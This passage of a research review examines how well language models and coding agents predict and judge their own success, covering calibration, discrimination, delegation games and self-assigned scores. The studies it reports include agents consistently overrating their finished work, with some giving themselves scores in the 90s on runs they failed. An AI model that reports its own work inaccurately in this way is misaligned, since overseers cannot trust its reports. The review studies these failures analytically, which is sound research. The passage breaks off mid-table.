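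In a separate experiment, the models gave ratings before answering and could then decline to answer. Claude's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer rose from 28% to 35% when it first rated its confidence, and to 39% when it first rated the effort it expected to need. Gemini almost never declined, and its accuracy barely changed, although its effort ratings helped distinguish questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. These ratings are closer to forecasts, though a reasoning model could still have solved the question before rating it.

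### Comparison with people

Models' confidence may respond even less to difficulty than people's does. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high school, college and expert level. The models' confidence changed less with difficulty than that of the people in Moore and Healy's experiments. The comparison is loose, because the original questions weren't available and the models answered different ones.

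Xu and colleagues asked for estimates in several ways. In the ordinary method, the model answered a question and stated its confidence in that answer. In a quiz version, it answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right. In a third version, the only one of these to ask for an estimate in advance, the model read ten questions and estimated how many it could answer correctly, and a separate prompt then asked for the answers.

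With the ordinary method, GPT-4o got 95% of the high school biology questions right, with a calibration error of 3 points, but only 35% of the expert chemistry questions, with an error of 49 points. If nearly all of that 49-point error was overconfidence, its average confidence on the expert questions was about 84%, which is only about 10 points lower than on the high school questions, although its accuracy was 60 points lower.

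Asking in advance worked better on difficult questions. GPT-4o's calibration error on expert chemistry fell to 16 points, which implies confidence of about 54%. Averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level, its error fell from 23 to 13 points, Claude's from 33 to 14, and Llama's from 27 to 14. But only GPT-4o's confidence became clearly more responsive to difficulty. The other two mainly became less confident about everything, which in the linear model is mostly a fall in $a$. This reduced their calibration error on hard questions and increased it on easy ones. Llama's error on college biology, where it got 90% right, rose from 1 point to 17.

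All three models also stated higher confidence when told to answer as an expert than as a layman, although their accuracy was similar in both roles. Their stated confidence therefore depends partly on the persona they are given.

### Newer models

More recent tests also tend to favour stronger models. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models released in 2025 and 2026 the same 200 private multiple-choice questions, and asked for an answer and a probability in one reply. In each generation, the larger model had a better Brier score than the smaller one. Some of that advantage comes from getting more questions right, but two comparisons largely avoid the problem:

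| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |

In both pairs, accuracy barely changed while the Brier score improved considerably. The newer Claude models seem to have got better at judging their answers, at least on these questions. Newer models from other companies don't always improve in this way. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a Brier score of 0.367, the worst of the 15 models and much worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.227.

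Difficult questions do not always produce overconfidence. One category in *ConfidenceBench* contains questions that a model lacks the information to answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The stronger models gave their answers about a 25% chance of being correct, the rate expected from guessing among four options, but were right more often than that, so they were underconfident on some of the hardest questions in the test. These questions are plainly unanswerable, whereas a model may fail to detect the difficulty of a logic puzzle that it gets wrong.

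Models seem better at recognising extreme difficulty than at making finer distinctions. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, models identified the hardest tasks as hard, but their difficulty ratings for the other tasks barely tracked their success. Adding a red herring to a problem hurt performance most when the model had rated the problem easy.

All of these experiments use self-contained questions, and most ask for confidence only once the model has an answer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a small test closer to agents' work, in which models searched a folder of financial documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was marked right 83% of the time when it had only the relevant documents and 79% of the time when it had to find them among irrelevant ones, but it was about 98% confident in its answers in both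 cases. Anthropic's Fable 5 was much better calibrated. The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, so the true overconfidence was probably smaller.

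## Predicting success before starting a task

Models in those experiments gave most of their confidence ratings after choosing an answer. The first large study of forecasts made before answering suggested that bigger models forecast better.

### Early results on model size

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied four Anthropic language models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. Each model answered every trivia question in a training set 30 times. If 20 of its answers were right, its chance of success on that question was about two in three. The researchers then added an extra output to each model and trained the whole model to predict its success rate from the question alone, before writing or seeing an answer. They called this predicted probability P(IK), for "I know".

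On new trivia questions, the largest model's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.86 and were very well calibrated, while the smallest models had larger calibration errors. Kadavath and colleagues also tested the trivia-trained forecasts on arithmetic, story completion and Python programming. AUROC generally rose with model size on all three, although the largest model's scores ranged from 0.93 on arithmetic to 0.61 on story completion. Calibration on these unfamiliar tasks was often poor, mostly because the models were underconfident. The forecasts also changed sensibly when the prompt included new information. A 52-billion-parameter model gave itself an 18% chance of correctly answering which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. This rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

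These forecasts came from models that had been trained on a record of their own right and wrong answers. An agent asked for a percentage may have had no such training. Apart from that training, the four models had learned only to continue text, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that models with further training, such as chat assistants, would be less well calibrated.

### Forecasts on 1,140 coding tasks

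Barkan and colleagues asked chat models from three families (Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude) to predict their success on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python tasks. They told each model to estimate, without solving the task, its percentage chance of solving it in a single attempt, and warned that a later failure would have very serious consequences. In a separate run, the model wrote the code, and the researchers used the benchmark's tests to check whether it had succeeded. They ordered the models in each family by their average score on four benchmarks of coding and knowledge, including BigCodeBench itself.

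Every model was overconfident despite the warning, and most discriminated better than chance. Barkan and colleagues had expected more capable models to do substantially better, but only the Claude family fitted that expectation. Its overconfidence fell with every step up in capability, and its AUROC appeared to rise from a low level. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models. Those two families showed no trend in either measure.

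Forecasts did not clearly get worse with capability in any of the three families. All the models faced the same tasks, so newer models could not have looked more overconfident just because their tasks were harder. But on a fixed set of tasks, the hard-easy effect tends to lower overconfidence as models succeed more often, which could explain some or all of Claude's improvement. It also makes the lack of a trend in the Llama and GPT families slightly discouraging. If their success rates rose, their overconfidence should have tended to fall, unless their predictions rose about as fast as their success.

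AUROC is more informative here, because a model that makes the same prediction for every task can't raise it by succeeding more often. But changes in capability can still affect it. A stronger model may solve many of the plainly hard tasks that a weaker one fails, and fail mainly where the difficulty is hidden, for example in a requirement that is easy to misread. Its AUROC could then stay flat even if it had become better at judging its own abilities. Claude's rising AUROC is therefore the most favourable result in the experiment, and the flat AUROC of the other families is ambiguous.

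Each family contains only a handful of models, so one unusual model could create or hide a trend. The larger problem is that the models had to forecast with reasoning switched off and reply with only a number. GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest models in the experiment, normally reason before they answer, and some of their ability to judge a task may depend on that reasoning. However, in the same researchers' multi-step experiment, the models that could reason predicted their success no better than the others.

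Two other findings suggest that the models' stated chances of success are worth studying. When models could accept or decline paid coding contracts, their choices closely followed those stated chances. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that agents' estimates were better calibrated before the work than after it. Barkan and colleagues also found that their AUROC scores were similar to those from an experiment by Cash and colleagues on trivia and hand-drawn pictures, in which models distinguished their successes from their failures about as well as people did, or better.

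### Tasks that combine two skills

An agent's work usually requires several skills at once, so a forecast of success has to allow for failure in any of them. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested such forecasts with questions that each combined two of eight domains, such as arithmetic and factual knowledge. In a fresh conversation, the model gave its confidence, from 0 to 100, that it would answer a given combined question correctly.

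Wang's main measure is the extra error on combined tasks compared with a single domain. For combined task $t$, let $\hat p_t$ be the stated confidence and $A_t$ the actual accuracy, and let $\hat p_{a}$ and $A_{a}$ be the same quantities for the first of its two domains alone. Then

$$\text{combined-domain error}=\frac1N\sum_t\Bigl(\bigl|\hat p_t-A_t\bigr|-\bigl|\hat p_{a}-A_{a}\bigr|\Bigr)$$

Suppose a model is 80% confident about arithmetic and answers 70% of the questions correctly, so its error is 0.10. If it is also 80% confident about a task that combines arithmetic with facts and then fails, its error on that task is 0.80. The task contributes the difference, 0.70, to the score. A score of zero means the model's predictions are no further off on combined tasks than on single domains.

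In the original run, with about 25 tasks and 15 models, scores ranged from 0.500 to 0.943. Wang describes this as a universal failure, but the scores are weaker evidence of failure than they appear. If a model attempts each combined task once, $A_t$ can only be 0 or 1. A model that correctly gives itself a 50% chance on every task is then off by 0.50 every time. If it is also perfectly calibrated in single domains, it scores 0.50, even though no forecaster could have done better. The measure also ignores whether predictions were too high or too low, so a high score doesn't by itself show overconfidence.

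A simpler comparison in a larger run supports Wang's conclusion better. This run tested 16 models on 112 tasks, four for each of the 28 pairs of domains. Every model's average confidence was above 73% and its accuracy was below 54%, so all of them were overconfident by at least 19 points.

Low responsiveness would be enough to produce this result, even if models have no special difficulty with combining skills. If a model has a 70% chance of getting each of two parts right, and the parts are independent, its chance of getting both right is 49%. A model that predicted an 80% chance of success on every task would then be overconfident by 10 points on single skills and 31 points on combined ones. Wang balanced the tasks between domains in which a model was strong and weak, and the average error was still 0.529, but this balancing doesn't make combined tasks as easy as single ones.

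The five Llama models in the study give some idea of how the error changes with size:

| Model | Original run | Larger run | 95% interval, larger run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.577 | 0.588 | 0.519 to 0.649 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.807 | 0.583 | 0.512 to 0.646 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.551 | 0.434 | 0.350 to 0.518 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.797 | 0.446 | 0.375 to 0.514 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.500 | 0.485 | 0.421 to 0.545 |

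In the larger run, the three bigger models had lower errors than the two small ones, but error didn't fall further from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters. Llama 3.3 70B's error nearly halved between the runs, so the original 25 tasks are weak evidence. Wang also concludes that scale doesn't improve calibration in the Llama 3.1 family, but bases this on the gap between a model's accuracy when it bets on its answer and its accuracy when it answers normally. That gap compares two success rates and involves no prediction, so it can't show whether scale improves calibration.

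### General difficulty and self-knowledge

A model can forecast its own success fairly well without knowing anything about itself, just by recognising which tasks are hard for language models in general. Of Barkan and colleagues' 1,140 coding tasks, 271 were solved by every model in their original line-up and 193 by none. On these 464 tasks, 41% of the total, a forecast of one model's success would have been equally accurate for any other model in the line-up.

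The distinction matters because self-knowledge should stay accurate as a model becomes more capable, but a general sense of difficulty, learned from what people have written about hard problems and weaker models, might not.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether a model's forecasts of its own success contain information specific to that model. Before each attempt, they asked 20 models to answer yes or no to whether they could solve the problem. The problems came from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific coding. If the forecasts reflected each model's own abilities, a model that answered yes to a problem should have been more likely to solve it than one that answered no. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when there is a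 perfect one.

The average tau was 0.037 on general knowledge questions and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. This small correlation disappeared when Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, so it reflected differences in overall ability. A model that often succeeds and often predicts success will tend to outperform one that rarely does either, whatever the question.

One mathematics benchmark, MATH, seemed to be an exception. Its average tau was 0.072, and the signal remained among equally accurate models. But it came almost entirely from pairs in which only one model had training in reasoning. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often worked out the solution. Barkan and colleagues switched reasoning off to avoid this problem. Working out the solution is a practical way to forecast success on a short problem, but it can't work for a task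 that takes hours.

The models largely agreed on which questions looked hard but differed in how readily they predicted success. On the general knowledge questions, a single shared scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. A question's position on that scale correlated at 0.59 with its position on a similar scale of actual success. The correlation fell to 0.23 when the researchers removed questions on which nearly all the models succeeded, failed, or gave the same forecast. The models could identify trivial and impossible questions but were poor at predicting success on the questions in between, where a forecast is most useful.

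*LLM Metacognition*, an earlier analysis of 19 models by Pareto AI, where Moran and Whiting work, found that a model's average confidence on these questions was almost unrelated to its average accuracy. If the same held for coding, overconfidence on fixed tasks would fall steadily as accuracy rose. That happened in the Claude family but not in the other two families.

Moran and Whiting also compared two ways of predicting one model's results. The first was the model's own forecast, averaged over 20 repetitions. The second was the share of all the models that said yes to the question.

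| Benchmark | Model | AUROC, own forecast | AUROC, all models' forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (law) | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| SciCode (scientific coding) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
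| SQuAD (general knowledge) | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |

The group's forecast was better in six of seven cases and about equal in the other. This is good evidence that a task's general difficulty helps predict success, but weaker evidence that models lack self-knowledge. Averaging many forecasts cancels individual errors, so a group can beat a single forecaster who has some private information. In mathematics, the group also included reasoning models that had tried the problem. A yes-or-no answer also can't show small differences in confidence.

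A stronger model can also predict a weaker model's success better than the weaker model can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which of their own and each other's answers were correct on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. Qwen predicted Llama's results better than Llama did. Qwen could do this partly by recognizing the right answers, so the researchers repeated the test without showing the response. They again concluded that the models had little information about their own correctness that other models lacked.

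### Evidence of some self-knowledge

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate a model's self-knowledge from the general difficulty of the questions. They took two models of the same size and design, trained on different text, and compared their forecasts on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average forecast was 46% on the 650 questions that only it got right and 41% on the 826 that only model B got right. Model B's averages were 48% on its own questions and 41% on A's. General difficulty can't explain why each model gave higher forecasts on its own questions, but a difference of about six points is of little use for choosing which model to send a question to.

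Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found a similar pattern inside three small open models. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using its internal activity after it read the question but before it answered. Classifiers that used another model's activity usually did about as well. But the models had the same result, right or wrong, on roughly 80% of factual questions, so whatever predicted one model's success mostly predicted the others' too. On factual questions where the results differed, classifiers that used a model's own activity predicted its success about 5% better than those that used another model's. Using a model's own activity gave no advantage in mathematics.

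Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a model's internal activity reflects whether it has retrieved a fact from memory. Fixing a bug is more like solving a mathematics problem, which often has no stored answer to retrieve, so the advantage on factual questions may not carry over to agents' work. The percentage a model states also may not reflect its internal signals.

Models' confidence seems to partly reflect how famous a subject is. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares models' confidence with the subject's fame and with whether the model knew the fact. The confidence of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama models was more strongly related to fame than to knowledge, while the confidence of Claude models was related equally to both. Among obscure subjects, models were slightly more confident about facts they knew, but knowledge accounted for only about 2% of the variation in their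 confidence.

The room for self-knowledge is also limited by how much models differ. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which deals with predictions of behaviour rather than success, offers a way to estimate it. Let $r$ be the correlation between one model's results and the average of other models' results, and let $k$ be the highest correlation that noise in the measurements would allow. The share of predictable variation that is specific to the model is then at most

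$$1-(r/k)^2$$

If $r$ is 0.8 and $k$ is 0.9, the share is 21%. A forecaster with no self-knowledge could in principle predict the remaining 79%. Estimating this share for agents' tasks would show whether weak self-knowledge matters much in practice.

### The delegate game

Stated confidence may also understate how well a model can judge its own abilities, since training can shape how it talks about itself. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids asking models for their confidence. In its delegate game, a model first sees how a teammate did on other questions. It then receives a series of difficult questions and can answer each one or pass it to the teammate, with the goal of maximising the number the team gets right. A model that can judge its own abilities should keep the questions it can answer and pass on the rest.

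Ackerman tested 17 models on science and factual questions, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. The models had answered all the questions in an earlier test, which showed what they could do without a teammate. Ackerman controlled for general difficulty using features such as topic, question length and how hard people had found the question. For some models, the controls also included the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

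Many models were still more likely to pass on questions they had got wrong in the test. The effect was small: the correlation between earlier success and the decision to answer was at most 0.3. If a model gets half the questions right and passes on half, a correlation of 0.3 means that it makes the right choice 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The correlation was low partly because models changed nearly 30% of their answers between the test and the game, which made earlier success an imperfect measure of whether they would answer correctly in the game. Decisions to pass or answer had a stronger correlation, up to nearly 0.5, with a model's uncertainty as measured by the probabilities it had assigned to the possible answers.

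Newer models did better on all four sets of questions, and the trend was statistically significant on three. This is some of the best evidence that self-knowledge has been growing with capability, since the controls remove much of the effect of general difficulty. But the strongest models didn't always do best. Ackerman suggests that GPT-5, tested without reasoning, did poorly because it was reluctant to delegate. Nearly all the OpenAI models tended to answer rather than delegate, and some models hesitated to delegate even when the teammate had a perfect record. An earlier report on the experiment, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that Claude models did better than expected for their capability and Gemini models worse. Training seems to matter as well as scale, which may also explain why Barkan and colleagues found a trend in only one family.

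Surface cues often influenced the decisions at least as much as the models' own uncertainty did. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation were misleading. For example, several models delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 delegated well enough for its team to beat both its own score and the teammate's. It did so on two sets of questions, by 5.4 and 8.6 points.

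The game is close to a forecasting test, but a model might settle on its answer while deciding whether to give it. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model only chose whether to answer or delegate, and models could still succeed.

### The newest models

Most published forecasts of this kind come from models released before mid-2026. The newest models in Moran and Whiting's study include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their successors can complete much longer tasks, but there is little evidence yet on how well these newer models predict which tasks they will complete.

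Models may still have the old weaknesses, judging by their confidence in finished answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether models could identify a teenager's writing. Claude Fable 5 was 68% confident on average, and only slightly more confident when it was right (a correlation of 0.12). Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 gave ratings close to 88% almost regardless of the question. Across the whole experiment, confidence ratings predicted which model had answered much better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. However, this is one unusual task, and people might also find it hard to know when they had judged a writer's age correctly.

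Forecasts by agents on multi-step tasks are rarer still. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports results for an older, small model, Qwen2.5-7B, doing household chores in a text-based simulation. Within the first few steps, its confidence separated the tasks it tended to complete from those it tended to fail, with an AUROC of about 0.83. Before the first step, its confidence didn't distinguish successful attempts at a task from failed attempts at the same task (AUROC 0.53 in one set of results, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.62). At that point the agent has the same information on every attempt, and what separates success from failure hasn't happened yet, so this second result isn't a failure of self-knowledge.

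## Judging success during and after a task

In several experiments, agents' estimates of their own success did not improve as they worked on a task, and in one they got worse, even though the agents learned more about the task as they went.

### Estimates after every tool call

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues expected models' predictions to improve as the models learned more about each task. They ran five OpenAI models and five Anthropic models on 499 of the 500 SWE-Bench Verified tasks, counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two models. They told each model that they were judging the accuracy of its estimates and that some tasks might be impossible for it, and they asked for a new estimate after every tool call.

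All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models all became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident.

Task difficulty can't explain these changes. A model's tasks and results are the same whichever step one looks at, so its actual success rate is constant, and overconfidence can change only if the average prediction does. For a forecaster that uses its information well, the average shouldn't drift at all. If $p_s$ is its estimate after step $s$, then

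$$\mathbb E\bigl[p_{s+1}\mid\text{information after step }s\bigr]=p_s$$

An agent that expects to be 80% confident after its next tool call should already be 80% confident. Its confidence should rise on some tasks and fall on others, and over many tasks the changes should roughly cancel. If an agent starts out overconfident, a drop in its average confidence is a useful correction. The Sonnet models' average confidence rose, moving further from their success rate.

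Their discrimination followed a stranger course. AUROC rose during the early steps and then fell below its starting value. Barkan and colleagues found that Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which separated those tasks from the rest. On tasks they went on to fail, their confidence rose too, but slowly, and eventually it caught up. An invented example with three successes and three failures shows how this works:

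| Stage | Estimates, solved tasks | Estimates, failed tasks | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 65%, 75%, 85% | 60%, 70%, 80% | 23 points | 0.67 |
| Early steps | 90%, 92%, 95% | 65%, 75%, 85% | 34 points | 1.00 |
| Late steps | 90%, 92%, 95% | 88%, 93%, 94% | 42 points | 0.56 |

By the late steps, every estimate is close to the top of the scale, and the small remaining differences are of little use for predicting which tasks will fail.

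Several Sonnet models regained some of their lost ability to tell successes from failures when the researchers asked them to reflect on their submitted edits. The researchers had earlier asked whether the model would fix the problem with its remaining calls, and now asked whether its edits had fixed it. The models evidently had information about their failures that was missing from their running estimates.

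The OpenAI models did better at this. AUROC rose as they worked for all of them except GPT-5.1 with reasoning. Four of the ten models ended with a significantly higher AUROC than they started with: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning. The reasoning models predicted their success no better than the others, and sometimes worse, although Barkan and colleagues had expected training in reasoning to encourage models to notice and correct their mistakes.

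This is some of the best evidence that more capable models judge themselves worse. All the models faced the same tasks, and those that solved more of them usually had no higher AUROC. But the contrast in how overconfidence changed comes from only one weak model, GPT-4o, and one family of stronger ones. GPT-4o may also have had an easier job judging itself, because a model that fails often probably runs into more visible trouble, which is a good reason to lower its estimate.

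### Web research and command-line work

In a study of web search, agents became less overconfident as they worked, whereas the Sonnet models had become more so. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, gave five open-weight models difficult research questions and had them state their confidence at every search or page visit. Halfway through, the models were 77% confident on average, although only 31% of the runs would succeed. By the end, their confidence had fallen to 65%, reducing their overconfidence from 46 percentage points to 34.

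Discrimination also improved, but mostly at the final step. Average AUROC was about 0.60 halfway through a run, still below 0.70 at the 90% mark, and 0.85 at the final step. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. Confidence halfway through a run mostly reflects a line of search that the agent will soon abandon. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 60% over three unproductive searches and was down to 55% when it tried a new combination of search terms. That search led to the right person, and the agent's confidence rose to 85%. On the hardest set of English questions, 87% of runs contained at least one such change, and the average was 8.5.

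Agents can't abandon earlier work as easily when it has changed files or settings. On 89 command-line tasks, three of the models judged their own success with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end. They also changed direction less often, which is consistent with earlier work being harder to abandon.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because they pool different tasks. An agent can get a good AUROC by recognising hard tasks, even if it can't tell which attempts at the same task will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* separates the two abilities and finds the second harder, even for agents trained to state their confidence. The researchers also worked out the halfway point only after each run had ended, so nobody watching a live run would know when it had reached that point.

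Bigger models didn't judge their finished research any better. Final AUROC, averaged over the three sets of questions, was 0.86 for the smallest model (27 billion parameters) and 0.80 for the largest, Kimi K2.6 (one trillion). DeepSeek-V3.2, the second largest, had the highest average at 0.88. The models come from four developers, so these results are weak evidence that size makes a model's judgment of its own work worse, but they don't support the idea that size improves it.

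### Before, during and after the same tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates of success made before, during and after harder coding tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical fix changes about 100 lines across four files. A separate agent running on the same model made the estimates. Before the work, this agent could read the task and the project's code. Afterwards, it could also read the proposed fix. It could not run anything at any stage.

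The table gives the average estimates, with AUROC in brackets. The last column comes from assessors that had instructions to look for bugs.

| Model | Success rate | Before | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

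The overconfidence is large and well established. An assessor that had seen GPT's finished fixes gave them an average 73% chance of working, but only 35% worked. For Gemini, the average estimate was 77%, and 22% of the fixes worked.

More surprisingly, AUROC was higher before the work than after it in all three models, although the later assessors had strictly more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible fix distracts the assessor from how hard the task is. One task involved a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. The early assessor gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would need the exact name of an internal option and could not look it up. The later assessor saw tidy, sensible code and gave an 82% chance, but the fix failed.

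This finding is shaky, however, because each model had only 22 to 35 successes. The 95% interval for GPT's AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 for the early estimates and 0.46 to 0.70 for the later ones. The abstract of *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* cautions that the differences are "not always significant", but none of the three is significant. All three point the same way, but this is only weak evidence because the models attempted the same tasks and the results aren't independent. The paper also describes the early estimates as better calibrated. That was true for GPT, but Claude's calibration error was about the same before and after the work, and Gemini's was higher before the work (0.77) than after it (0.66). A safer reading is that seeing the finished fix helped much less than one would expect.

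Assessors became less confident as the researchers showed them the first quarter, half and three quarters of each run. Claude's average estimate of the chance of success dropped from 58% to 37% to 17%, GPT's from 67% to 47%, and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. Confidence fell about as much on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed, so the drop did little to distinguish them. Claude's fell slightly more on its successes, by 46 points compared with 38 on its failures. Subtracting 20 points from every estimate at each checkpoint would have produced nearly the same numbers. Only Gemini's AUROC improved, from 0.49 to 0.64.

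Once the fix was complete, Claude's average estimate rose from 17% to 61%. The success rate was 27% throughout, and a good forecaster's average would not have moved that far in the last quarter of the work. The more likely cause is the change in what the assessor saw and was told to do. During the task, it was asked whether the approach was sound and whether the agent showed signs of confusion, while the final assessor had only a finished fix to read.

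The same point helps explain why this experiment appears to conflict with the earlier one, in which Claude models grew more confident as they worked. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a second agent to review an incomplete record of it. The models and tasks also differed, so neither change in confidence is good evidence of a lasting trait in Claude models.

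### Asking the model to look for bugs

Telling the assessors to look for problems lowered overconfidence by 13 to 15 points in each model. It also reduced the calibration error of their verdicts on finished fixes, from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT. In one failed fix, the agent had added a single line so that a library catalogue would return a new identifier. An assessor without the instruction found the line reasonable and put the chance of success at 85%. The assessor told to look for problems read further, noticed that later code would drop the identifier from the output, and put the chance at 25%.

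Any instruction that makes an overconfident model gloomier will improve its calibration, though, even if the model learns nothing about the fix. In the linear model of the hard-easy effect, this is a fall in $a$. Real insight would lower the estimates more on fixes that fail. Kaddour and colleagues checked for this:

| Model | Fall on successful fixes | Fall on failed fixes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
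| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

The instruction just lowered all of GPT's estimates. A simple statistical correction of its ordinary estimates did far better, with a calibration error of 0.01, though a low calibration error doesn't require any insight either. Gemini and Claude seem to have found real faults, and their AUROC rose, but the gaps between the two columns could still be due to chance (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

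The bug search raised the cost of an assessment from $0.23 to $0.52, and every model was still overconfident by at least 20 points. However, it made agreement between models more informative. With ordinary instructions, before starting a task, all three models forecast the same result on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were right. With the adversarial instructions, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared forecasts were right.

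Each model was judging work by a copy of itself, but a small test with 25 tasks counts against the idea that models were overconfident because they favored their own work. Both GPT and Gemini gave GPT's fixes a higher chance of success. GPT's estimates averaged 74% for its own fixes and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's averaged 91% for GPT's fixes and 72% for its own. GPT succeeded more often over the full set of tasks, so both models may have rated its fixes higher because they were better.

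### Scores that agents give themselves

In preliminary studies for their benchmark of running time, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked newer agents to grade their own work. The tasks came from ProgramBench, in which an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and must rewrite the program from scratch. Hidden tests measure how much of the original's behaviour the new version reproduces. An agent's self-score is therefore a guess at a percentage, not a probability of success, but subtracting the actual score still shows whether the agent overrates itself.

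Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 passed 65% and 61% of the tests on average, and both overrated themselves by about 20 points. Their self-scores had little relation to how well they did on each task. In a later study with newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol still overrated itself consistently, and on several runs it gave itself a score in the mid-90s when it had scored below 50%. Opus 5 usually underrated itself by more than 10 points, and gave itself 86% on two runs where it had scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

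The hard-easy effect could explain why Opus 5 underrated itself, without any change in its modesty or self-knowledge. Opus 5 averaged 96.8% on these tasks, and Sol averaged 82.0%. An agent that averages 96.8% can overrate itself by at most about 3 points on average, but it can underrate itself by much more. Opus 4.8 scored 65% and overrated itself by 20 points, so its self-scores must have averaged about 85%. An agent that always gave itself 85% would overrate itself by 20 points with Opus 4.8's results and underrate itself by 12 with Opus 5's, which is close to what happened.

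If this is right, Opus 5 should overrate itself when it does badly. It did so in the one case available, in which Opus 5 and Sol each tried to rebuild php-src, the source code of the PHP programming language. One scored 7% and the other 14.5%. Both recognised that the work had gone badly but still gave themselves around 70%, at least 55 points too high. Opus 5's true score was more than 80 points higher in its two near-perfect runs than in this one, while its self-score was about 16 points higher, which implies a responsiveness of roughly 0.2. Three hand-picked runs can't establish that figure, but they are consistent with an agent that starts from a high default score and adjusts it only slightly.

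The timing of the question might also matter. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were told at the start to print a self-score before stopping, while Opus 5 and Sol were asked how well they had done in a separate message after they finished. That message could have lowered their answers by suggesting that something was wrong. The wording also changed. The earlier instruction asked for an estimate from the agent's "own sense of effort", which an agent might interpret as a question about how hard it had tried.

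Sol is the main evidence that timing is not the whole explanation, because it was asked the same separate question and still overrated itself. These studies do not rule out that Claude models are more sensitive to the question than OpenAI's. Asking Opus 5 for a score within the task, and Opus 4.8 for one afterwards, would show whether they are. For now, difficulty explains the reversal well enough that Opus 5's low self-scores are weak evidence of whether its self-knowledge is better or worse than its predecessor's.

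### Search results and running code

An agent's tools affect its confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, without tools, with instructions to use a tool, and after further training in using it. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. The researchers averaged the model's confidence in its answers to the questions it got wrong in all three set-ups.

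| Questions | Tool | No tool | Instructed to use tool | Trained to use tool |
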